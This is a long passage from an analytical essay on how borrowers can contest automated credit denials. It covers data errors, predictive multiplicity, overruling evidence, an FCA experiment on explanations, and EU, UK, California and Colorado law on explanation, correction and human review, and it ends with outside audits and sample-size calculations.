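An anchor can conflict with a person's view of what is a good enough reason for approval, such as large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conflict, too, shows only an error nearby, but their argument is weaker here. In their counterexample, the person is at 0.55 and the rule of thumb covers only people below 0.5, so it doesn't apply to that person. If a reason were sufficient for approval and applied to someone, denying that person would be wrong by definition, whatever the anchor was. In practice, it is hard to show that such a rule has no exceptions, because large debts, for example, can outweigh large savings.

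### A wrong entry in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One of them, proof of a wrong input, applies to the applicant. Her card statement shows that her utilization was low, and correcting the entry lowers her version 1 score from 1.5 to −2.5. If version 1 is right about her true file, the lender denied her even though her features warranted approval.

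The correction has to change the decision. If the bureau had wrongly reported the delinquency instead, removing it would give her a score of −1.5, and the lender would still deny her. She would have good reason to get the entry fixed, but not to have this denial reversed. Some errors matter only in combination. If the delinquency and the inquiries were both false, correcting only one would still leave her denied, but correcting both would give her a score of −4 and an approval. A reviewer should therefore enter all the proven corrections before rerunning the model.

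A lender can reasonably accept some mistakes in bureau files in exchange for fast decisions, until someone produces a statement showing that an entry is false. The 12% cutoff sets how much uncertainty about repayment the lender will tolerate, and that does not cover a false entry it can correct by reading one page.

Version 1 would approve her corrected score of −2.5, which is half a point below the cutoff, as it approved everyone else with that score that day. The lender might object that the case is too close to call, but she is asking it to apply its own rule to her true file, and a cutoff gives a definite answer even in close cases. The result depends on using version 1, since version 2 would give her true file a score of −1 and deny it.

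### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender insists on using version 2, and the applicant asks how much that denial depends on chance. The lender trains 20 models on the same loans with the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All 20 forecast about equally well, but 8 approve her true file and 12 deny it. Researchers call a group of models that fit the data equally well a Rashomon set, and they call disagreement within it about one person predictive multiplicity.

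Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

P( *d̂*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*) ) ≥ min{ P( *d̂*(*x*) = 1 ), P( *d̂*(*x*) = 0 ) }

If her features warrant approval, the 12 of 20 models that deny her are wrong, so the chance of error is 0.6. If they warrant denial, the 8 models that approve her are wrong, so the chance is 0.4. Nobody knows which is true, but either way the chance of error is at least 0.4.

The theorem assumes that her recorded features are true and that the lender's model and the 20 others are random draws from the same process. It also assumes that there is no good reason to think the lender's model is better than the others, and that the lender did not choose the 20 with her file in mind. The first assumption would have failed in March because of the false utilization entry. All 20 models would have used that entry and might all have denied her, so the estimated bound would have been zero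 even though the denial was wrong.

The 0.4 is the chance that a randomly drawn model misjudges her, not the chance that this denial is wrong. Version 2 has already denied her, and that denial is right or wrong depending on what her features warrant. If they warrant denial, version 2 was right, even though 40% of the possible models would have wrongly approved her. The theorem does not give the probability that her features warrant denial.

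Twenty models also give only a rough estimate. If 8 of 20 approve her, that result is compatible with about 22% to 61% of all such models approving her. The estimate of disagreement also tends to be too low, because it always uses the smaller of the approving and rejecting shares. If all possible models split evenly, groups of 20 would give an average of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. But lenders may not need huge numbers of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small groups came close to the amount of disagreement among about 2 million models, as long as the groups varied in both their training data and their settings.

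How much the disagreement matters depends on the forecasts behind the votes. Suppose the 12 models forecast her risk at 13% and the other 8 forecast it at 11%. All the forecasts are close to the 12% cutoff, so approving her and denying her are almost equally reasonable, and the split doesn't make the denial wrong. If the lender reversed every denial like this, it would in effect raise its cutoff and put other people on the borderline. Now suppose the 12 forecast her risk at 27% and the other 8 forecast it at 3%. In this case the lender knows very little about her and should look for more information before denying her. A lender that reports multiplicity should therefore give the range of forecasts along with the votes.

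Letting a random starting point decide who gets a loan is different from accepting the risk that borrowers default, so a lender that accepts some error can't treat a 0.4 chance as just part of the business. The lender can largely remove the effect of the starting point by averaging the forecasts of the 20 models. The averages in the two examples are 12.2% and 17.4%, so she would still be denied in both, but the denial would depend much less on chance. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes correcting models so that they disagree less, and weighs this against any loss of accuracy, but applicants benefit only if the models come to agree on the right answer.

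The result also depends on which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes every model of a given type whose error on test data is within a tolerance *ε* of a reference model *f*₀:

*R*(*ε*) = { *f* : err(*f*) ≤ err(*f*₀) + *ε* }

This is easy to check, but it can be too generous for deciding individual disputes. If the models are flexible enough, someone could change only version 2's decision about the applicant's file and get a model with almost the same error. This would work for anyone the lender denied. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the models to come from the same selection process. However, the lender designs that process and can make the disagreement look small by leaving little to chance. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026)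 notes that arbitrary results can also come from variation in the training data, so a fair test should retrain on different samples of past loans.

### A fact the model never considered

Overruling evidence is a fact outside the model's features that would change which decision is justified. Freiesleben and colleagues use the analogy of a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. She can show her drafts and handwritten notes to the professor, who will take them into account. A model with fixed features cannot consider evidence outside those features.

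On the log-odds scale, the effect of a new fact *e* is easy to calculate:

new score = old score + ln[ P(*e* | defaults) / P(*e* | repays) ]

Both probabilities are for people with the same file. Suppose the applicant can prove that she has paid her rent on time for two years, which version 2 does not use. If, among people with her true file, 80% of those who repay could prove this but only 25% of those who default could, the logarithm is ln(0.25/0.8), or about −1.16. Her score falls from −1 to −2.16, which means a default risk of about 10%, so the lender should approve her.

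The same evidence would not be enough for someone whose accurate file scored 1.5, because it would lower the score only to 0.34, a risk of 58%. To bring the score down to the cutoff, a new fact would have to be about 33 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. Overruling evidence therefore helps borderline applicants most, because a modest fact can change the decision.

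But the lender usually doesn't know the 80% or the 25%, because it has never collected rent records. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to explain why the fact matters. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

They support this with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The theorem holds for a cutoff of 50%, but not for this lender's. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 10% risk of default. The lender approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence shows that 100 of them have a 5% risk and the other 100 have a 15% risk. The lender now denies the riskier group, 85 of whom would have repaid, and 5 people in the safer group default. The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 90.

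The conclusion still holds if we weight the errors by what they cost the lender. A 12% cutoff makes sense if one default costs as much as turning away about 7.4 good borrowers. If turning away one good borrower counts as one unit of cost, the total falls from about 148 to about 122. So more evidence helps the lender by its own standards, but can also lead the lender to turn away more people who would have repaid.

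Lenders can fairly object to the cost of reading whatever applicants send. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence, but the argument that new evidence never hurts assumes that getting it costs almost nothing. Applicants will also send only evidence that helps their case. A sensible compromise would be for lenders to consider documents they can verify from applicants whose scores are near the cutoff.

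### Whether people can spot a wrong decision

This evidence is useful only if people notice that something is wrong. The best test so far of whether they do comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each person five invented credit-card applications. Participants saw the applicant's true details, the decision and an explanation, and were paid for correctly judging whether to accept or challenge each decision.

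One application was a correct approval and one was a correct rejection. The other three were incorrect rejections:

- **Wrong data.** The lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm rejected someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single debt collection account.
- **A relevant factor ignored.** The algorithm did not consider another applicant's income of £280,000.

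The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the averages for past applicants. The other three listed only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was. Two of these also gave the sources and averages, and one of those two added the exact rule. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments with the first explanation, and the change in percentage points with each of the others.

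| | All data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

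People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, rather than whether the rule was good. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not design the experiment to test it.

The results are more encouraging for someone in the applicant's position. More than 90% of people challenged the decision based on wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered this share from 95% to 93%, so sending her the whole calculation would probably not make the mistake much harder to find.

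It is easier to notice that a decision is wrong than to say why. The messages in the experiment warned that the lender would reconsider only if the person gave a valid reason. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of the people who challenged the decision based on wrong data after seeing all the data chose the right reason from a list, compared with 80% of those who saw only the factors used. Of everyone shown all the data, about 64% challenged the decision and chose the right reason, compared with 76% of everyone shown only the factors used. When the algorithm put too much weight on one factor, only 12% to 19% of challengers chose that as the reason. Most of the others said that it had ignored relevant information, which is almost the same complaint.

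The experiment probably makes spotting errors look easier than it is. Participants were given the applicant's true details, whereas a real borrower may have to look up an old balance. The researchers also warned participants about errors, and three of the four rejections were wrong. Someone who challenged every rejection and accepted the approval would have scored 80%, though few people could have done this, since about 94% accepted the correct rejection.

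The two errors of logic are also debatable. Belton and colleagues decided which decisions were correct using their own simplified model of missed payments, and a cautious lender might defend rejecting someone with a recent debt collection account. Every group received an explanation, so the results show only how the explanations compare with each other, not whether any of them is better than none.

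*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who saw no explanation with people who saw either importance scores for each feature, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values. It did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary counterfactuals improve understanding and trust.

People may read too much into explanations of automated decisions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) imagines a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have got the loan. If the model is complex, it may be wrong to conclude, as people naturally would, that anyone with a similar income and a low balance could get approved by saving about $10,000 more. The paper proposes adding a card to each explanation that gives an interpretation valid for that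 model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used interviews to study how people misunderstand explanations when they look for information that the explanations do not contain. Its first chatbot answered people's questions with further explanations, but did not tell them when an earlier conclusion had been unfounded.

The gap between confidence and accuracy in the FCA experiment shows that asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for testing what they do with it. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked which of two messages would be more useful to a bank's customer. In one example, the bank tells Cora that it would have rejected her even if she had asked for a much smaller loan. The longer message adds that this is because she is 57. That detail could be what she needs to challenge the decision as age discrimination, but asking which message is more useful does not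 test whether she would realize it.

### When disputes reach the courts

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including credit, housing and employment. Of the 120 that had ended, people who got at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who got none won 1 of 11. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

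The difference is striking, but it is weak evidence of how much access would help a typical applicant. People with strong cases are more likely to go to court and to get evidence once there, and Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains the pattern. The measure of access also partly reflects the strength of the claim. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalized applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that it was biased. A single researcher classified every case.

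The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after comparing results across applicants and showing that the company's hiring software filtered out people over 55. An explanation of one rejection might never have revealed this. All six cases against online platforms failed, even though the plaintiffs had full access to evidence about the algorithms, because Section 230, a US law, shielded the platforms from liability.

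## What the law entitles a consumer to see and demand

Few people go to court over a refused loan, so most depend on what they can get by asking. The law can entitle them to five things: to know that a model took part, to get reasons, to see their data, to have errors corrected and to have a person look at the case again. Each would help the applicant to a different extent:

| Entitlement | What she would get | How far it takes her |
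|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model was used | "We used an automated system" | She knows there is something to ask about |
| Reasons | Delinquency, recent inquiries | She checks two entries that are correct |
| Her data | "Utilization: high", from a named bureau | She can spot the mistake |
| Correction | "Utilization: low" | Her file is right, but she still has no loan |
| Human review | A second decision on the corrected file | She gets the loan, if the reviewer uses version 1 |

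The US Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of her file from the bureau named in the notice if she asks within 60 days. If she disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Even then, no general federal rule requires the lender to reopen the denial. She can apply again, but version 2 would deny her.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 also gives people the right to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information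 about the logic involved".

The leading case on that phrase is CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain it. Dun & Bradstreet replied that the logic was a trade secret. A federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had disclosed enough, although it had added nothing. The little information CK had received indicated good creditworthiness, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. CK appealed, and a Vienna court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

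The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. However complex the system is, the person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court tied this requirement to Article 22, since people can hardly contest a decision whose grounds they do not know.

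The court also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation would reveal the error in the applicant's file only by chance. The judgment is more helpful when a model has been retrained, because a company that has to explain the principles it "actually applied" should presumably explain version 1, even if it now uses version 2.

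Under the Court's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The claim alone does not justify a refusal, but the person has no automatic right to see everything. A national law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that trade secrets come first. The process suits a lender with a valuable formula, because an official can check the formula without publishing it, but it is slow. The Vienna court's questions reached Luxembourg in 2022, and the Court answered them in 2025.

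### How much a signature changes

A company could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. The Court had already limited this in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, the bureau could also say that it decided nothing, while the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked.

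Newer EU law depends less on whether a human took part in the decision. The consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. A borrower can ask for a clear explanation, state her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment. If the rejection was based on a database search, the lender must also give her the result, details of the database and the categories of data it considered. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to what the applicant needs, because it directs her to the bureau and lets her ask the lender for a review.

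Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk credit scoring to December 2027, so Article 86 will probably do little for borrowers before then.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For borrowers the change is smaller than it sounds, because lenders could often already make such decisions under the contract exception.

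New rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when a system's output substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, people can learn how the system processed their information and what it produced. With some exceptions, the business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws, so the new rules may help rejected borrowers less than other consumers.

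Colorado's test is instead whether the output "materially influenced" the decision. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) describes the rules the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. The rules presume that a score about a person materially influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut this, the company needs evidence of what else its employee looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

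The table compares two loan officers. One glances at the applicant's score of 1.5 and signs, while the other reads her whole file and is free to disagree.

| Law | Rights apply when | Officer who glances | Officer who reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The decision is solely automated | Probably | Probably not, unless a bureau's score largely settles it |
| EU consumer credit rules | The assessment involves automated processing | Yes | Yes |
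| UK | No human is meaningfully involved | Probably | No |
| California | The output substantially replaces human judgment | Yes | No |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision | Yes | Presumably, unless the company shows otherwise |

Colorado's October draft presumed that an automated output had influenced a decision when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful employee and an accurate model will often agree. That is true, but the applicant cannot know how the loan officer reached the decision, while the lender can record it. The presumption gives the lender a reason to fill in the "human action" field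 of its decision record properly.

### What Colorado's act gives a rejected borrower

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about lending, housing, insurance, employment, education, health care and essential government services. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, which is too late for the applicant. Suppose instead that a Colorado lender makes the same mistake about another woman on 2 March 2027 and replaces version 1 with version 2 on 1 June.

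Before the decision, the lender must tell her that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. By 1 April, 30 days after the denial, it must send her a plain description of the decision and the model's role in it. It must also tell her about her rights and how to request more information. On request, she can learn the system's name, its developer, its version number "if applicable", and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. If the lender bought the model, it must give her only those details that the developer has supplied.

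She can use a version number to insist that a later review examine version 1, which makes it harder for the lender to rescore her quietly with version 2. But the review also requires that somebody has kept version 1 itself. The act requires the lender to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision, until 2 March 2030 in her case, compared with 25 months under Regulation B. Under the act, these records "may include" version identifiers and logs of changes, but they don't have to. A lender could therefore tell her that version 1 turned her down and have no copy of version 1 to check.

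The act is stricter with developers, whose records must include version identifiers and logs of changes. Developers must also notify the companies that use their systems of any "material update". A change, including one to the model's parameters, counts as a material update if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect do not count.

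Version 2 shows how hard this can be to apply. It changes the decision on only one of 16 possible files, but that file could describe a handful of applicants or a tenth of them. A developer should find out how many before deciding that the update is immaterial. In a system that keeps learning, small updates can also add up. If a model's weight for a short history rose by 0.01 every night, it would gain version 2's 1.5 points in 150 nights, although no single update might seem material. Developers should therefore compare the model with both yesterday's version and the last one they reported.

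Borrowers would not hear about any of this directly, because the notices go to the companies that use the system. A lender that builds a model purely for its own use is not a "developer" under the act, so nobody has to issue a notice when the lender retrains the model.

### Reasons, in the statute and the rules

The act requires a description of the decision and of the model's role, but it does not mention reasons for it. The Colorado attorney general's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 to fill in the details and took comments until late October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

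The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required companies to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome. A company could have cited "credit score and length of employment" but not "internal standards." If a principal reason was a score, the company would have had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant who has to pay a double deposit learns that a system scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach. This provision closely resembles the position on complex models that the CFPB withdrew in 2025.

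Under the August draft, borrowers would have gained less than tenants. A lender that had sent a federal adverse action notice would not have had to meet the state's standard for reasons. It would only have had to explain how to get further information, such as the version number and data sources, and how to use the new rights. The rejected woman could still have received "delinquency" and "recent inquiries" as reasons, with no score, while a tenant charged a high deposit would have received the score and the data.

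The August draft of the rules listed loans, payments, deposit accounts, check cashing and installment plans as financial services. The adopted November definition expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This matters to existing borrowers because a model may select them for collection long after a lender approved them. The August draft had already implied that debt collection was covered, since one of its examples involved a bank that sent a card debt to collections.

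In October there was still disagreement about how specific the reasons should be. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on that month's draft, asked for reasons specific to each decision. In its hypothetical example, a job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If they learn instead that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, they can question the count, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew. "Utilization: high, from a January balance" would help a borrower in the same way.

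### Correcting the file and running it again

A borrower in Colorado can ask the lender how to obtain the personal data it used and how to correct entries that are wrong. The act does not require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The woman does not need the lender to change 1.5 to −2.5 by hand, because the score will change once the lender corrects the utilization entry and runs the model again. The exemption does more harm when a lender's model uses a bureau's score, because the borrower cannot correct that score at the lender and has to find the error behind it in the bureau's file.

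The Colorado Department of Law's August draft made correction a way to reverse a decision. It defined reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the correct data, and required the company to send the person the result. If a company had got an entry from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word would be enough to show that the entry was wrong. A lender would probably offer the bureau's report as documentation, so the woman should still find her card statement.

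The draft did not specify which model version to use for the second run, and this matters because its deadlines are long enough for the model to change. Suppose the lender takes all the time the draft allows. It sends the notice on 1 April. The consumer asks for her data that day and gets it 45 days later, on 16 May. She sees the mistake, asks for a correction at once and gets an answer on 30 June, when version 2 has been in use for a month. Version 2 would deny her corrected file, which version 1 would have approved. A rule requiring the company to use the version in force on the day of the original decision would prevent this.

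The lender may also not have the evidence. Her utilization figure came from a bureau, which got it from a card company. The August draft required companies to name each source, including the original source of data that came through a broker. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would have given a company without the relevant data 15 days to list every third party that held it, with instructions for exercising rights against each. The Chamber wanted companies to have 45 days and to name only their direct source.

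The Chamber has a point about long chains of data brokers, where nobody may know the original source. In consumer credit the chain is short, and the bureau's file normally identifies the card company, so a consumer can start with the bureau's name. Correcting the bureau's file alone does not reverse the earlier denial, though, and if the lender corrects only its own copy, the next lender will receive the same mistake from the bureau.

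### What a human reviewer has to do

Colorado also gives people an opportunity for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider any available relevant primary evidence, and not simply default to the model's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, though the company does not have to disclose its source code or model weights.

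The August draft illustrated this with a property company that refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rule violations, when the record omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the model would not help, because it never received this information, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence. The draft would have allowed for this kind of overruling evidence.

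In a less encouraging example, a store's system denies someone a credit card at the checkout. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the credit score was below the threshold, so he confirms the denial. A reviewer who treated the woman's case this way would also confirm her denial, because version 1 worked properly but used a false entry. The draft told reviewers to use what the person had written in the request to choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. Her best chance is therefore to name the entry and attach the statement. If she wrote only that the decision seemed unfair, the reviewer might check whether the system worked properly but not whether the entry was true.

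The draft barred automated systems from assisting in a human review, but a reviewer sometimes needs the model. An employee can redo version 1's sum on paper, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. The draft partly allowed for this by letting a review include fixing a faulty system and running the decision again. A sensible reading would let the reviewer use the model to recalculate a score but not to judge whether the complaint is justified.

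Under the draft, whether a review was commercially reasonable depended on the harm, whether it could be undone, the company's size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers, among other factors. The company had to prove that a review was unreasonable, and a review was presumed reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. Denial of a personal loan would rarely qualify for that presumption. But reading one card statement costs very little, so a lender would struggle to justify refusing. It could more easily refuse to audit a whole model for one borrower. The adopted rules also specify when a company may decline a review, according to PYMNTS.

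Under the draft, even a company that agrees to a review may take 45 days, though it should suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. Suspension could keep a tenant in an apartment, but it does little for someone who never received a loan.

### Who is left out, and who can enforce the act

The act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. A bank customer whose account is frozen because a model suspects fraud therefore gets no notice, correction or review under it. Some secrecy is justified because a thief could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time, but the exclusion also covers innocent customers, who may have no other way of learning what went wrong. A narrower exclusion could let the bank withhold its reasons but still require it to give the customer a human review.

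Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on algorithms and outside data count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most health-care organizations are also exempt from the act's main duties, but they have their own, shorter list of required disclosures when they use such a system to decide who gets financial assistance.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights. A borrower whose lender ignores her request can complain to the attorney general's office, but the act gives her no new right to sue. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation the office considers fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the work in the financial year 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office told businesses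 that it would first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A single wrong utilization figure is neither, so in the early years her rights under the act will depend mostly on whether the lender is willing to respect them. She keeps any rights she already had under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Cost, trade secrets and the missing justification

Business groups wanted more time as well as lighter duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology groups, banking groups and others complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short period before the rules took effect. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication and for an estimate of compliance costs, because the department had not produced one. The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy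 group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

Asking for a cost estimate is reasonable, and the costs probably vary widely between duties. Sending someone the entries a model used about them is cheap once the lender keeps proper decision records. Human review costs more because it takes an employee's time in every case.

Crenshaw argued against disclosing final scores because people could use them to work out a model's logic, which may be a trade secret. This concern is fair for a model as small as version 1 but much weaker for one with hundreds of inputs, and a lender could reduce the risk further by giving a range instead of an exact score. Crenshaw proposed disclosing the categories of data behind a score instead. If the woman received only categories, she would learn that the lender had considered her utilization but not that it had recorded her utilization as high. No lender can plausibly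 call the fact she needs a trade secret, because it is about her own credit cards.

Colorado's act lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something. Nobody automatically checks the claim, so Colorado lacks the safeguard that the EU Court required in CK's case. The August draft had a stricter rule for developers, who had to give the legal basis for withholding information from their business customers and find another way to convey what those customers needed. It would help to extend that duty to the information borrowers receive and to let the attorney general inspect disputed material in private.

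A lender could disclose all the data and the formula without explaining why it used them. Contestability, in its comment on the Colorado rules, distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A borrower who accepts her data and her score can still ask why the lender chose those weights and that cutoff, but none of the five entitlements clearly obliges the lender to answer.

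Requiring a lender to justify the rule in every case would be expensive, and most borrowers would gain little. The lender could instead record its reasons for the rule once for each model version, including the evidence for the main weights and the reason for the cutoff, and give that record to a reviewer or regulator on request. It needs that evidence anyway to decide whether the model is fit to use. A reviewer with this record could tell a borrower whether the rule was meant for someone in her situation.

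## Testing a system from outside

The rights described so far let a borrower learn about her own case, but even a full and honest account of it would miss some faults that appear only when someone compares her case with other people's. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative and two partners, contains a small example. On 10 September 2025, a group of shoppers looked up the same bottle of ketchup at the same Washington supermarket on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. They all saw a sale price of $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some of them and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others.

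An outside audit, a test of a system by people who see only its outputs or the data its users can obtain, collects such cases. It can produce strong evidence against a company but little about any one customer. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women with equivalent files. If it treated the women as it treats the men, it would approve about 10 more of them. Assuming the 50 women it already approves would keep their loans, about 10 of the 50 denied women were denied because of their sex, but the totals don't show which ones. A denied woman who knows only the totals has about a one-in-five chance of being among them. That may be enough to make the lender recheck her file, but not to reverse its decision. A pattern settles individual cases only when it has almost no exceptions. For example, if hiring software rejects every applicant over 55, each of them knows that their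 age alone was enough for the software to reject them.

### Four levels of access

What a tester can establish depends on what the tester can see:

| Access | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often each group gets approved, or what it pays | Whether the groups' files differ |
| Outputs for inputs the tester chooses | Whether changing one entry changes the result | Results for files nobody tried, and any data the company adds |
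| Decision records | How the company treated real people with similar files, and with which model version | Results for other files, and whether the recorded entries are true |
| The model and its training data | The result for any file, and where a rule came from | What the company did in practice, and whether a customer's entries are true |

To a tester who sees only outputs, a 10-point gap between men and women might mean that the lender treats them differently, or that more of the women who applied have short credit histories. A tester who can choose the inputs can remove this doubt by submitting two files that differ in one entry. If the model has no random element and the two decisions differ, a single pair proves that the entry matters for that file. Such tests are hard to run in credit because the lender gets each applicant's history from a bureau, and a tester cannot easily invent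 a borrower. Testing prices is easier because anyone can open an account and see them.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, point out that outside auditors usually rely on publicly observable behaviour, so they often don't know what data a company collects or how it classifies people. For their own audit of the ride-hailing company Uber, they pooled records that drivers had requested under the right of access in European data protection law. Outsiders can get real decision records this way, but only for volunteers, and only in the form the company keeps. It is also slow, because companies often answer only after complaints to regulators or letters from lawyers. Binns and colleagues want laws to require more openness, and cite as an example Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest online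 platforms but does not cover lenders.

A regulator that has the model still needs the records to know what the lender actually decided, because an employee may have overridden the model or another version may have been in use on the day of the decision. A lender that wants to keep its formula secret could use the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to show that its answers came from the model it had committed to.

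### How many people a test needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = ( *z*₁ + *z*₂ )² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's power). The square of the first bracket is then about 7.85.

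For rates of 60% and 50%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. Halving the gap, to rates of 55% and 50%, roughly quadruples *n* to 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

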